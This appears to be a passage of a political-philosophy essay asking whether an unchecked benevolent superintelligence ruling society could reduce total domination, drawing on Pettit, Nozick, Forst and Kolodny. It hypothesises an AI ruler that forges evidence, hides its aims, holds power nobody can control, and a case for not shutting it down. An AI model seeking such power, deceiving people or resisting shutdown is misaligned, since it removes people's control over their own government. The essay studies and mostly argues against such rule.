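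If Bryan is right, the present total should include domination by everyone who has weapons or resources of this sort, as well as by husbands and employers. That helps the net-gain claim, because a superintelligence could disarm the general and restrain OPEC. But it would have more power than either of them, and Bryan's remedies would not work against it, since nobody could, for example, confiscate its missiles.

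### Whether a republican may use probabilities

Republicans have good reason to want the weighted calculation, which is the only one so far on which a total master clearly improves a fairly decent society. But if the chance of interference determines the amount of domination, a kind master who will certainly never interfere doesn't dominate his slave at all. The weighted total would measure expected interference, and the claim of a net gain in freedom would become the much easier claim that people would suffer less interference.

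Pettit thinks being in someone's power is a concern however unlikely they are to interfere, so he would not accept the weighted total as a measure of domination. He does give non-interference a smaller role, saying in the handbook chapter that it can help to compare two regimes that score equally on republican grounds. That role does not apply to the regimes in the example, which score 250 and 1,000.

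Pettit does accept one kind of probability. Bryan reports that Pettit calls his position "bounded probabilism", on which a republican counts existing power in full but weights possible future power by how likely it is to arise. Lovett's expected sum works the same way.

This could matter for a superintelligence with hardwired limits. Suppose engineers make it unable to interfere with nine-tenths of people's basic liberties, so it scores 0.1. If there is a 5 percent chance that the limits will fail and its score will rise to 1, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.145. If it replaced the state, the expected total would be 145, well below the present 250. A republican can accept this calculation, because the superintelligence doesn't have the extra power until the limits fail. But a superintelligence that could already interfere with everything would score 1, even if there were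 only a 5 percent chance that it would choose to interfere.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, look for another way to exclude remote dangers. In their model, someone interferes with a choice if the value they place on stopping it, *v*, is at least as great as the cost of doing so, *c*. Suppose two friends share a house. One of them could lock the other in, but would face a long prison sentence, so only a very strange person would do it. Ingham and Lovett say that we can ignore the possibility that the friend is such a person if nobody would act differently were it common knowledge that the friend was not, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on.

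They compare this with a slaveholder who would only have to cross a hot lawn to tell the foreman to punish a slave. The walk is a trivial inconvenience, and the slave has reason to flatter him in case he thinks it worth the trouble. In another example, a wife is certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her from taking a job. Employers don't know this, so they are slow to recruit her, and she has less reason to train. If his good intentions became common knowledge, she and the employers would act differently. The possibility that he would forbid her to work therefore still matters, even though she gives it a probability of zero.

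In this model, law protects people from a manager but not from an unchecked ruler such as a superintelligence. A fine gives Ana's manager a reason not to retaliate, but the superintelligence would have almost nothing to lose by harming people, so even a slight preference for doing so would be enough to make it act. People would also have many reasons to behave differently if they learned for certain that it would never turn on them. They might stop softening their criticism of it, for example, or stop hiding food from it.

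After a few generations, though, people might already be living as if the superintelligence would never turn on them. Common knowledge that it was safe would then change nothing, so by this test its hostile versions would no longer count, even though it would have as much power as before. But a slaveholder whose kindness was common knowledge would pass the same test. Ingham and Lovett avoid this result by assuming the normal conditions of slavery, in which a master's intentions are never that clear to everyone. A superintelligence's intentions might be that clear, so it could pass the test, but only if a master whom everyone knew to be kind passed too. Even then, it would probably not pass completely, because Ana would plan her life differently if she knew that it would never limit her working hours for her own good. Its paternalistic versions would therefore still count.

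A simpler compromise is to let probability affect the score but never reduce it to zero. Suppose a power counts in full if its holder will certainly use it, for some fraction *a* of that if its holder will certainly never use it, and proportionately in between otherwise. The kindly master then still dominates his slave, though less than a cruel one does, and this also fits the case of the bully. With the probabilities used above, the present total is 55 + 195*a*, and the total under a fully unchecked superintelligence is 10 + 990*a*. The superintelligence lowers the total only if *a* is below about 0.057. A republican could therefore accept the net gain in this example and still hold that the kindly master's slave is dominated, but only if he is dominated less than a seventeenth as much as a slave whose master is certain to interfere.

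## Whether one kind of domination may be accepted to reduce another

Many people would object to putting a superintelligence in charge even if doing so would reduce the total amount of domination. They might say that nobody may place people under an unchecked ruler, even to free others from their masters. This is an objection to premise 4, the claim that non-domination is a value to promote, and it would apply however large the reduction was.

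### Promoting and honouring

Vera hates dishonesty. Three of her colleagues pad their expense claims every month, and she could stop them by pretending that auditors were on their way. Her one lie would prevent many others. Someone who thinks she should tell it wants her to promote honesty, which means acting so that there is as much of it as possible overall. Someone who thinks she should refuse wants her to honour honesty, which means never being dishonest herself, even when that would lead to more honesty overall.

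People can also either promote or honour non-domination. If a government could free a thousand workers from unchecked employers only by giving a secret inspector unchecked power over ten other people, a promoter would compare the numbers and probably approve. An honourer would refuse, because the government itself would be putting those ten people in the inspector's power.

Honouring non-domination limits an agent's own actions, so what it requires depends on who is acting. Engineers who put an unchecked superintelligence in charge would subject everyone to it, whereas a bystander who was merely pleased about it would subject no one. A superintelligence that honoured non-domination could not accept the position, because holding it would already be domination, so only one that promoted non-domination would accept it.

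The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a theory under which people should minimise the total number of rights violations, and called it a "utilitarianism of rights" because it adds up violations as a utilitarian adds up pleasures and pains. An official who followed it might have to punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many people. Nozick preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

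Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. It makes sense for one person to put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But when one member of a society suffers for another, there is no larger person who gains overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 300 with a private master would exchange that master for the superintelligence, but the other 700 would acquire a master without losing one. Nozick's reasoning implies that the 700 should not be given a master to free the 300 from theirs. It also implies that Ines could accept the superintelligence's rule for herself, since people can waive their own rights. But she could not accept it only for herself, because a machine strong enough to rule everyone would have power over her neighbours whether or not they had agreed.

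Nozick's constraints would not clearly exclude the superintelligence. They protect people from force, theft and fraud, which are kinds of interference. A superintelligence that only stopped men like Karl from hitting their wives might violate none of these constraints. To rule it out, a republican needs a constraint against dominating people, which is much harder to formulate. If even a democratic power to make laws dominates people a little, as Ingham and Lovett believe, a ban on all domination would forbid every state. The constraint would have to be narrower, perhaps a ban on subjecting people to a power they have no share in controlling.

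### Non-domination as a goal for the state

Pettit argues in the third chapter of *Republicanism*, which presents non-domination as a political ideal, that the state should promote it. Wu (2016) summarises the argument in *Republican Freedom Against Pluralism*. Non-domination is a primary good, meaning something people have reason to want whatever else they want. If individuals had to secure it on their own, the result would probably resemble Hobbes's war of all against all. A state can secure it for them, so the state should aim at it. At least initially, the state should treat non-domination as a goal to maximise and not as a constraint on its own actions.

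According to Wu, Pettit allows that achieving more non-domination may require some incidental acts of domination by the state, such as granting Parliament special prerogatives. The state can justify these acts as parts of a larger scheme that reduces domination overall. So Pettit's theory permits accepting some domination to reduce the total, as the net-gain claim requires.

The example is modest because a parliament with special prerogatives still faces elections and a free press, while the superintelligence's power would be the whole scheme rather than one part of it. But a promoter can't object to the size of that power alone, since size matters to a promoter only through its effect on total domination. If a little state domination is acceptable because it prevents more domination elsewhere, then a lot of it is acceptable when it prevents even more.

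Pettit takes a further safeguard from John Rawls, reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit each other. In a passage Wu quotes, Pettit says that a good political ideal should be hard to question and turn out to prescribe the measures that seem right on reflection. If maximising non-domination led to arrangements that people still found intolerable after careful thought, that would be evidence against maximising it.

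An unchecked superintelligence is a difficult case for this test. Few republicans would endorse one on reflection, even if they were sure that it would reduce total domination. They could come to accept the ruler, change how they add up domination, or decide that the state should not always maximise non-domination. Wu objects that once other judgements can overrule this goal, non-domination becomes just one political value among several. That is probably true, but most people could accept it. The objection is more serious for the net-gain claim, because that claim relies on freedom alone to show that people should welcome the superintelligence.

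Republicans also disagree about how much priority non-domination should have over other values. Lovett and Whitfield say that it may have absolute priority, either as a side constraint or through a strict priority rule, or may be one principle among many. They cite Pettit's *Republicanism* as an example of absolute priority. This is consistent with describing Pettit as a promoter, because a state could refuse ever to sacrifice non-domination for economic growth and still be willing to sacrifice one person's non-domination for another's. The net-gain claim requires only a willingness to make trade-offs between people's non-domination.

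McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, describes Pettit's theory as a combination of an ideal of freedom, an account of constitutional democracy and a consequentialist morality, which judges actions and institutions by their results. He thinks republicans may do better without the consequentialism and suggests that non-domination might then fit more easily into a broad theory of equality, but he doesn't think they could drop Pettit's conception of democracy. If he is right, someone could consistently accept Pettit's definition of domination, agree that a superintelligence would reduce total domination, and still reject the superintelligence.

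### The sheriff who frames an innocent man

Pettit considered a case much like Nozick's mob before he wrote *Republicanism*. In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), he and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the criminal justice system should promote what they called dominion, an early version of the ideal that Pettit later named freedom as non-domination. Despite its name, dominion has nothing to do with *dominium*, the power of private masters.

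In *Republican Criminology and Victim Advocacy*, Braithwaite and Pettit (1994) restate the theory that police, courts and prisons should increase dominion in society. A person has dominion when nobody has arbitrary power to interfere in her affairs and public, transparent arrangements assure her of this. Neofascist movements in Eastern Europe may give unemployed young men a taste of political participation, they say, but this benefit is small compared with the harm to Turks who live in terror. Someone who thought dominion should be honoured rather than promoted would condemn such movements without making the comparison.

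The standard objection to theories of this sort is that they would require a sheriff to frame an innocent man if that would prevent a riot. Braithwaite and Pettit deny that theirs would. If people even suspected that an official might do this, they would no longer have visible assurance that nobody held arbitrary power over them. Dominion would then be in danger throughout the society, not just for the man who was framed.

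This answer may depend on the sheriff's limitations. Suppose that in a town of 10,000, framing Tom would save 40 people from losing their dominion to rioters. If there is a 5 percent chance that the truth comes out and everyone in town loses their dominion, the expected loss is the dominion of about 500 people, so the sheriff should not frame Tom. A superintelligence that could forge flawless evidence might face a risk of only 0.1 percent. The expected loss would then be about 10 people's dominion, plus Tom's, which is less than the 40 saved, so a promoter of dominion would have to recommend framing him.

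A defender of the theory can reply that the damage comes from suspecting that an official *may* frame someone, and people can suspect this without catching anyone. Everyone under the superintelligence would know that it could frame them undetected. If they also knew that it was trying to maximise dominion, they would know that it would frame them whenever doing so increased the total. So it would have to hide its aims as well as its forgeries. It could promise never to frame anyone, but this would not be enough for dominion, because nobody could hold it to the promise.

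Other parts of the theory count against an unchecked guardian more directly. Braithwaite and Pettit want the system to check every form of power that it gives its agents, through review procedures, appeals or credible professional self-regulation. They also insist on counting what people lose when the police, courts and prison officers become very powerful. A superintelligence that replaced all three and answered to nobody would be what they want to avoid. Its self-restraint could not plausibly qualify as professional self-regulation, which works, when it does, because members of a profession discipline one another.

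They also favour doing less when in doubt, since almost every criminal justice intervention is certain to do some harm to dominion and its benefits are uncertain. The guardian's power would likewise do harm from the first day, while its benefits would depend on the guardian turning out as its builders hoped. This is a good reason for people in the real world to hesitate, but it is a weaker objection to the net-gain claim, which assumes that the superintelligence is benevolent and would succeed.

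Braithwaite and Pettit call the requirement to check every power a theorem. They derive it from the aim of promoting dominion and from beliefs about how officials behave and what citizens fear. If an unchecked guardian would produce more dominion than any checked system, the theorem would be false in that case and the aim would support the guardian.

Whether this could happen depends on whether dominion comes in degrees. If people have it only when nobody has arbitrary power over them, nobody would have any under the guardian, so the guardian couldn't increase the total. If people can have more or less of it, Ines might have more once Karl has lost his power, even though the guardian has gained some. Braithwaite and Pettit define dominion in the strict way, but they often write as if it came in degrees, for instance when they discuss damage to it and how to restore it. The reasoning rules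 out an unchecked guardian on their strict definition, but only makes one hard to justify if dominion comes in degrees.

It also gives weak protection to unpopular people. The political scientists Scheingold, Olson and Pershing doubted that average citizens worry about arbitrary power over pariahs, because they can't imagine themselves in a pariah's place. Braithwaite and Pettit replied that many people in Australia had felt such insecurity, including young people, black Australians and, during the war, Australians of German and Japanese descent. They may well be right, but their reply makes the protection of pariahs depend on how many other people identify with them. If a superintelligence framed only the most hated prisoners, and everyone else was confident of never becoming one, few people might feel less secure. An honourer would object on the prisoners' behalf even if nobody else was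 worried.

### A just order that nobody controls

Pettit's later work seems to pose a stronger obstacle to the exchange. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he separated the justice of a society from the legitimacy of its government. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) explains that social justice concerns the relations a state sets up among its citizens, while legitimacy concerns whether it can morally justify how it exercises power over them. A legitimate state may fall short of full justice, and an illegitimate state may create a broadly just order. The superintelligence would be an extreme case of the latter. Ines and Karl would live on fair terms, but neither would have any control over the ruler who arranged them.

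Pettit considers three possible grounds for legitimacy. The first is that the state benefits its citizens, and the second is that the people who run it are expert and equally responsive to everyone. The superintelligence would probably do better on both than any government in history. But Pettit holds that on the republican view neither can make a state legitimate. The slave's kindly master could meet both standards. That leaves the third ground, that the state does not impose an independent will on its citizens, which in his view requires them to share equally in controlling what it does.

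Pettit's (2024) reply to the German philosopher Rainer Forst, *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, applies the same reasoning to a benevolent elite that maintains good laws. Its subjects would depend on its goodwill, just as Ana depends on the superintelligence's, so Pettit concludes that democracy is necessary however good the laws would be without it.

This can be read as a ban on the exchange, on the grounds that legitimacy answers a complaint that no amount of justice can answer. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient without asking him and cures his illness. The surgeon can point to the cure if the patient complains that his scar hurts, but not if he complains that nobody asked him, however serious the illness was. Similarly, if Ana complains that she has no say in how the superintelligence governs her, it can't answer by pointing out that her manager no longer frightens her,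 or that it has done as much for a million other workers.

A similar worry comes up in the debate over judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws. Hickey (2022), in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, examines the charge that supporters of judicial review rank justice above legitimacy because they think judges know best. As his title indicates, he connects the case for judicial review with legitimacy instead. If judges' wisdom is a poor reason to let courts strike down laws, then a superintelligence should not be given power over everything just because it is wise.

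Pettit can also be read as naming two quantities that a promoter could still weigh against each other. His view that legitimacy comes in degrees supports this reading, and he treats legitimacy as all-or-nothing only for convenience. Both quantities also measure people's exposure to unchecked power, whether it belongs to their neighbours or to their government. And Pettit thinks a democracy should choose laws because they will protect people. He rejects the view, which he suspects Forst prefers, that laws protect people because a democracy has chosen them. So an order that protected Ines from Karl would have some value even if no democracy had chosen it.

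Pettit's account of what citizens owe a government also allows for weighing costs. He says that people who oppose a law in a legitimate state should work within the system to change it. If the state is illegitimate, they may try to replace the whole regime, provided the collateral costs are acceptable. They may still have to obey its fair laws in the meantime, because this obligation comes from the laws' fairness, not the state's legitimacy.

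Now suppose Ana discovers how to shut down the superintelligence, but knows that if she does, Karl and thousands of men like him will regain their power by the next morning. Pettit's theory lets her count this as a reason against shutting it down. If the reason is strong enough, she should leave the superintelligence running, even though it is illegitimate. She would be accepting one large public domination to prevent many private ones.

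This doesn't mean that Ana should have helped to install it. Pettit sees little practical point in asking whether states should exist, because they already do and nobody can abolish them all. That reasoning doesn't apply to people deciding whether to build a superintelligence. They would be creating the illegitimate power themselves, while Ana would only be declining to remove it.

On balance, the weighing interpretation fits Pettit's texts better. The distinction between justice and legitimacy shows that the superintelligence would be illegitimate however much good it did, but it doesn't rule out reasonably preferring an illegitimate ruler to a world full of private masters. Anyone who does prefer one has to accept that its subjects would be entitled to overthrow it as soon as they could do so without unacceptable harm. They also have to accept that citizens of a working democracy would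 lose their status as free people, which the subjects of a dictator already lack.

### Forst's objection to adding up

Forst would reject weighing one kind of domination against another. His theory starts from each person's right to justification, which means that others may not treat her in ways they can't justify to her. Pettit quotes a passage from *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* in which Forst (2013) finds it hard to "imagine a value that could trump that right". Forst calls the right categorical and doubts that a theory based on promoting good results can explain it.

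Forst also insists that people hold this right as active participants. A ruler must give them reasons that nobody could reject while respecting other people as equals, and they must be able to decide, in actual discussion, whether the reasons are good enough. It is not enough for the ruler to treat them in ways that it judges to be justified. As with Sparrow's standard for governments, explanations would not be enough if the superintelligence could carry on after everyone had rejected them.

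From this point of view, adding up domination treats freedom like a stock of goods. Ines receives some, Tom loses some, and an observer checks whether the stock has grown. Forst thinks justice is first about people's standing to make claims on one another, and only then about what they receive. In his terms, fundamental justice requires a structure in which people can demand justifications, and maximal justice requires that they use it to make their whole society justifiable. A superintelligence might give people excellent marriages and workplaces without giving them this structure, and Forst would say that it had not achieved fundamental justice.

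Kantian republicans reach a similar conclusion from Kant's idea of freedom, which is independence from constraint by another person's choice, as far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Because the law has to secure everyone's independence, it can't make Ines independent by taking away Tom's independence. It also can't simply express one agent's will, however good that will is. Kantians can still support state help for vulnerable people. *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, which argues for a "deontic" republicanism based on duties, defends a state duty to the poor.

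Pettit thinks that he and Forst disagree less than this suggests. He treats respect as a good to promote, but as an unusually demanding one. Respecting someone means refraining from mistreating them across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which mistreating them would be convenient. A person who would frame Tom if the numbers were right does not respect him even now. Pettit admits that one difference remains, because other goods can sometimes override a good. He doesn't think this is a problem, since a right would also have to give way in what Nozick called a "catastrophic moral horror". His example is a case in which killing someone is the only way to save millions of lives. (Nozick himself preferred to leave open whether side constraints would hold in such a case.)

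If rights have this exception, a supporter of the superintelligence might claim that it already applies, because tens of millions of people live in forced labour or forced marriage. That is certainly a moral horror, but Pettit's example concerns a single act that is the only way to prevent a disaster. The superintelligence would gain power over everyone, including people who had no part in these abuses, and it would keep that power after the abuses had ended. The exception would better support a limited emergency power that ended when the emergency did.

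### What refusal leaves in place

The promoter's best reply to Forst appeals to the claims of the people who would benefit. Suppose Ines asks why nobody has freed her from Karl, although a superintelligence could do it now. An honourer tells her that this would put Tom under a ruler he can't control. Ines might answer that she already lives with a ruler she can't control. Her claim not to be dominated is as good as Tom's, and refusing the exchange protects his claim by leaving hers unmet. If ten million other people are in her position, refusing leaves their claims unmet too.

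Honourers usually say that imposing domination is worse than failing to prevent it. This is fairly convincing from a private person but less so from a government, because governments help to keep private masters in power. A court would enforce the lease in Karl's name, and nineteenth-century English law gave husbands much of their power. Pettit also argues that victims of domination can address their complaint to whoever can put things right, even if that party is not to blame. So a government that could free Ines but chooses not to owes her an answer.

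It doesn't follow that the government owes her an unchecked superintelligence. The government could change the law on leases and pay for shelters without giving anyone unlimited power over Tom. She could use Forst's theory to demand these changes. As Pettit reports, Forst gives the worst-off members of society a qualified veto over social and economic arrangements that violate their basic standing as equals. Ines could use such a veto against laws that leave her at Karl's mercy, and both she and Tom could object to an unchecked ruler on similar grounds. These objections are compatible as long as some third arrangement would satisfy them both, which is one reason the alternatives matter.

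The hard case is one in which only two arrangements are possible and each leaves someone dominated. It is hard to believe that the number of people dominated should never matter in such a case. If ten million people could escape their masters only by subjecting Tom to an unchecked power, his claim not to be dominated would by itself be a weak reason to leave them under their masters.

But the superintelligence would dominate everyone, including Ines and the ten million others as well as Tom, so at least as many people would have a claim against it as now have one against a private master. An honourer could therefore agree to count claims when every option violates some, and still refuse the exchange. To change that result, a supporter of the superintelligence would have to show that each person's claim against it is much weaker than Ines's claim against Karl. It might be weaker because the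 superintelligence would be far less likely than Karl to use its power, or because it is less bad to be in the power of a machine than in the power of a man.

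## Whether subjection to a machine is as bad as subjection to a person

Ana's manager is a human being like her, but she has to take his orders. She may resent this partly because he ought to be her equal. If so, she could have less to complain about under the superintelligence, even if it had much more power over her than he ever did, because it is not a fellow human.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misread their own examples. He thinks having a master is bad because it makes someone the inferior of another natural person, meaning an individual like oneself and not a company, a state or a force of nature. Being exposed to a power does not by itself give someone this complaint.

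### What makes someone an inferior

Kolodny looks for complaints that more familiar theories cannot explain. Kolodny's draft paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a boss who has sufficient reason to fire an employee and sufficient reason to keep him. Suppose Ana's manager at a warehouse is in this position, and he tells her that she can keep her job if she washes his car. This seems wrong, but it is hard to say why. He has not touched her or her property, and he could have fired her without wronging her, so the offer seems, if anything, to improve her choices. Kolodny's explanation is that the manager has his power only to run the warehouse, so when he uses it to get his car washed, Ana becomes subject to him personally.

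In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) replies that this is an ordinary threat, because Ana could previously keep her job without washing the car. That seems right, so republicans can explain the example too. But Kolodny doesn't rely on one example. In his short summary of *The Pecking Order* (2024), he calls the argument for his theory cumulative and applies the theory to corruption, discrimination and the right to an equal say in government, among other things.

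One person can be another's inferior by having less power, less authority or less regard. Having authority means giving orders that people generally obey, and regard includes respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. Many of these inequalities are harmless because something tempers them. A flight attendant can give passengers orders, but only during the flight and only about a few things, such as taking their seats. An inequality also matters less if people can easily escape it, or if they are equals in some other relationship. Kolodny's extreme cases of inequality that nothing tempers are slavery and caste.

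Kolodny denies that a state can rank above a citizen, even though a state has enormous power that hardly anyone can escape. He asks what it would mean to be inferior to Indonesia or to Procter and Gamble, and calls the idea a category mistake. But people run states, and those people might rank above everyone else, so he wants to separate the office from the person who holds it. The office must exist for reasons that have nothing to do with the official's own interests, and the official must use no more discretion than those reasons require. A tax inspector who meets both conditions is not really exercising a power of her own. Kolodny's other conditions include that officials answer to citizens and that citizens have equal influence over how officials use their power.

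### How this could produce a gain

Applying the theory to a superintelligence goes slightly beyond what Kolodny argues. If a company cannot rank above Ana, perhaps a machine cannot either. Suppose the superintelligence ended every untempered hierarchy among humans, and no human controlled it or had special influence over it. Then no one, including Ana and Ines, would have a superior, and the complaint that Kolodny considers fundamental would largely disappear.

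The best argument for a net gain in freedom is that only subjection to other people counts as domination, because it does not require the machine's power to be small or unlikely to be used. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a fully unchecked superintelligence raised total domination from 250 to 1,000. On that view, the superintelligence adds nothing, and the total falls to zero.

Kolodny accepts that artificial agents can interfere with people in objectionable ways, so Ana could still object to the machine's rule against working more than twenty hours a week. But he thinks such complaints depend on how we can predict the agent will behave, so a power that it will predictably never misuse gives her no further complaint. The chance of a permanent failure would still matter a great deal, but as a danger to her rather than a present loss of freedom.

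The gain would also be in something other than republican freedom. Kolodny says that a person without superiors is free in the sense that no other individual is her master. But he offers this as a rival to non-domination, so a republican who accepts his argument has changed the definition of freedom on which the net-gain claim depends. A republican who keeps the original definition and still treats a machine's power as less bad than a person's would have to show that exposure to power is only a small part of what makes domination bad.

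### The people behind the machine

A superintelligence would be outside the human ranking only if its power were not really someone else's. Kolodny notes that when a family jointly owns a slave, the slave may be inferior to each member of the family because of the power they share. If five engineers could still change the superintelligence's goals, everyone else might be inferior to those five in the same way. (It would then no longer be a machine that humans cannot overrule.)

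The answer is less clear if the engineers chose the machine's goals and then lost control. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to critics, Kolodny (2025) says that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the social frameworks that shape everyone's lives, the others have a complaint about inferiority. By this standard, the engineers had a great deal of power over Ana on the day they settled the machine's goals. But Kolodny is concerned with ongoing relations, so her complaint should fade if the engineers then lived under the same rules as she did and had no more influence than anyone else.

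People could also gain unequal influence without controlling anything. A benevolent ruler would presumably listen to good arguments, and some people argue better than others or have more time to do it. If the superintelligence changed the rules of Ana's warehouse because a persuasive economist talked to it every evening, he would have more power over her working life than she had. The superintelligence could correct for this by giving less weight to eloquence, or it could ignore everybody, in which case nobody would have more influence than Ana because nobody would have any.

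It is odd that a ruler could satisfy a democratic standard by listening to no one. Kolodny does ask for more than equal influence. He also wants the people to be able to choose their highest officials, overrule them and give them directions that they follow, as Wilson (2024) explains in a review of *The Pecking Order*. But these controls are meant to keep officials from ranking above citizens, and that purpose disappears if no person holds the highest office. So the theory could require elections for a human president but not for a machine with far more power.

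The superintelligence would also have to avoid creating ranks among its subjects. Kolodny imagines a society that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Neither group is less safe, but the law shows more regard for white people. A superintelligence that protected Ana and her manager equally well could still lower her standing by treating injuries to him as more serious than injuries to her.

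### Whether a machine could be a superior

Kolodny gives collectives, offices and natural forces as examples of things that cannot outrank a person, but a superintelligence is not much like any of these. It might talk to Ana every day, remember her mother's illness, tell her what to do and explain why she was wrong. People might admire it more than any human being. It is much easier to imagine feeling inferior to a superintelligence than to a collective such as Procter and Gamble.

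Legal status would not settle whether subjection to a superintelligence is as bad as subjection to a person. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) distinguishes people, who belong to the human species, from artificial persons, which the law creates by giving entities rights. A parliament could make the superintelligence an artificial person, but corporations already have that status, and Kolodny thinks they have no place in the ranking.

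Whether people are inferior to another party seems to depend on whether it has a mind and a standing of its own that they could compare with theirs. It need not be human, because if intelligent aliens made themselves our aristocracy, we would surely be their inferiors. A difference in moral category doesn't always prevent ranking either, since a dog is below its owner, the comparison that troubles Sparrow. A scheduling program has no such mind or standing, but a conscious superintelligence with its own projects and opinions might. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, and this legacy might well make people react to a talking machine as they would to a superior. That reaction would not prove them inferior to it, but it would make them unhappy in much the same way.

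So the defense of a superintelligence cannot safely rest on its being outside the ranking. However, Kolodny's conditions for officials also apply to superiors in general, and a benevolent superintelligence could meet some of them. It would have no relatives to promote or personal chores to assign. It could act only for impersonal reasons, and use no more discretion than they required, more reliably than any human official. It would fail the condition of answering to citizens, and would meet the condition of equal influence only in the empty way described above. But according to Pettit, Kolodny leaves open whether avoiding subordination requires equal influence. A machine that ranked above us might therefore satisfy enough of Kolodny's conditions to be unobjectionable.

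### Pettit's reply

Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about things that merely could happen. If someone treats you well, he thinks, it should not matter that the same person treats you badly in some imaginary world. Pettit answers in *Domination and Subordination* that power is a fact about the actual world. A master dominates you because he can interfere with you now, whereas the mere possibility that a tyrant will one day arise is not domination. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, Ana is not in its power, though she may be one day. Once it governs her, she is in its power even if it is very likely to treat her well.

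Kolodny also agrees with Simpson that everyone is always dominated, because other people could combine against them. If so, an unchecked machine would only add one more master to those everyone unavoidably has. Pettit replies to Kolodny, as he and Lovett did to Simpson, that people who might combine are not yet an agent. This reply would not apply to a superintelligence, which would already be a single agent with the means to act.

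Kolodny has a better argument about the kindly master. Republicans say that the slave goes unharmed only because it pleases the master. This makes readers angry, and republicans take the anger to show that the master's unused power is objectionable. Kolodny suggests that readers are reacting to something the master does, which is to run another person's life as he pleases. A superintelligence that acted only for impersonal reasons would not do this, so it might be unfair to compare it with the kindly master, as republicans naturally would.

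We can test this by imagining a slave with no human master. He belongs to a company that runs entirely on software and has no shareholders or staff. The software has always let him do as he likes and would overrule him only for reasons unrelated to anyone's whims. Everybody else is in the same position, so no free people rank above him. Yet the software could sell him tomorrow if it decided to. It is hard to believe that he can object only to the chance that it will interfere with him. Pettit seems right that being in another's power is objectionable in itself, even when no person holds that power.

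Pettit also argues that goodwill can end subordination but not domination. On his reading of Kolodny, a stronger person's power makes a weaker person inferior only if the stronger person uses or welcomes that power, or the weaker person submits to it, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. So if Torvald wished Nora well and regretted his power over her, she would no longer be subordinate to him, but he would still dominate her.

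This may be slightly unfair to Kolodny. If submission is enough to make someone inferior, Nora would remain Torvald's inferior if she felt grateful for his restraint, however much he regretted his power. Pettit also calls subordination "essentially subjective", whereas Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* cites a passage of *The Pecking Order* for the idea that people who discovered they had been inferiors might still complain about the time before they knew. But Kolodny holds that good conduct in the actual world can be enough to prevent objectionable inferiority, and the rest of Pettit's point depends only on that.

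Kolodny's theory implies that an unchecked machine does less harm, but it also weakens the case for having one. If good conduct can end subordination, some of the private masters in the example subordinate nobody. Employers who give orders only for the sake of the work, and who would never ask anyone to wash a car, may already satisfy Kolodny's conditions. Taking away their power would achieve little by his standard, although it would matter to a republican. A superintelligence could also deal with many of the other masters by improving their characters, without governing anyone.

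### How much less the machine's power would have to count

Slavery involves both exposure to power and inferiority, so we can't learn from it how much each contributes to its wrongness. Pettit makes a similar point, quoting Jake Zuehl's claim that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". One could reasonably think that both matter. Being in a machine's power would then be bad, but being in a person's power would be worse because it is also an insult.

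In the example, whether a superintelligence would be an improvement depends on how much of the badness of domination comes from inferiority. Let *e* be the share that comes from exposure to power, with the rest coming from inferiority. A fully unchecked superintelligence outside the ranking would impose only the exposure, for a total of 1,000*e*. If the state's officials rank above citizens, the present total remains 250, and the superintelligence is an improvement when *e* is below a quarter. If the officials meet Kolodny's conditions, the state also imposes only exposure. The present total is then 150 from the private masters plus 100*e* from the state, and the superintelligence is an improvement when *e* is below a sixth.

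So a person who thinks the two matter about equally should still reject the exchange. To accept it, she would have to think that at least three-quarters of what is wrong with being in another's power comes from the power-holder being a person. That share is too high for many relationships. Ines may find it humiliating that Karl in particular can hit her and throw her out, but she also needs somewhere to live, and she would be just as exposed to eviction if a machine held the lease.

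### A structural account of domination

Dorothea Gädeke's version of republicanism is closer to Kolodny's theory than Pettit's is. As Icardi explains it, Gädeke begins with a mugger in a park who has a gun and could shoot anyone there. It seems wrong to say that he dominates everyone within range, but if he dominates only the person he is aiming at, domination becomes hard to distinguish from interference. Gädeke's answer is that power counts as domination only if it is robust. The mugger's power is merely opportunistic if he has caught someone alone and others would stop and punish him as soon as they turned up. It is robust if he is attacking a woman in a society whose sexist norms give men lasting power over women.

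Gädeke uses the term "systemic domination" for cases where social structures disempower someone, like the woman who avoids every man, even though no particular person has power over her. Icardi adds the example of an unemployed person in a capitalist society. No employer can give her orders yet, but she already occupies a lower position. Icardi argues that Gädeke's theory escapes Kolodny's main objections because, on that theory, the mere possibility of interference is not domination. She adds that it explains complaints by people who have no identifiable superior, which Kolodny's theory has trouble doing.

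Kolodny replies that Gädeke's theory is really a theory of inferiority. He says his own theory covers her cases, because having less power than others can make a person inferior even if those others have no power over that person. For example, in a society where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones, refusing someone a lift doesn't interfere with their choices, yet white people are better placed to get what they want. He also asks who the dominator is in systemic domination. Gädeke says that the people who sustain the norms are not dominators, and the people who benefit may be unable to affect those who lose. He suggests that one might call the beneficiaries a dominant group, but not a dominating one.

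Kolodny's use of the word "domination" is more convincing, since domination without a dominator is a strange idea. Icardi is still right that the unemployed person has a complaint, and both theories can account for it. This gives a superintelligence more to do. Blocking every act of interference would still not get the Black hitchhikers a ride. On Gädeke's account, stopping opportunistic muggers would not reduce domination, because they were not dominating anyone.

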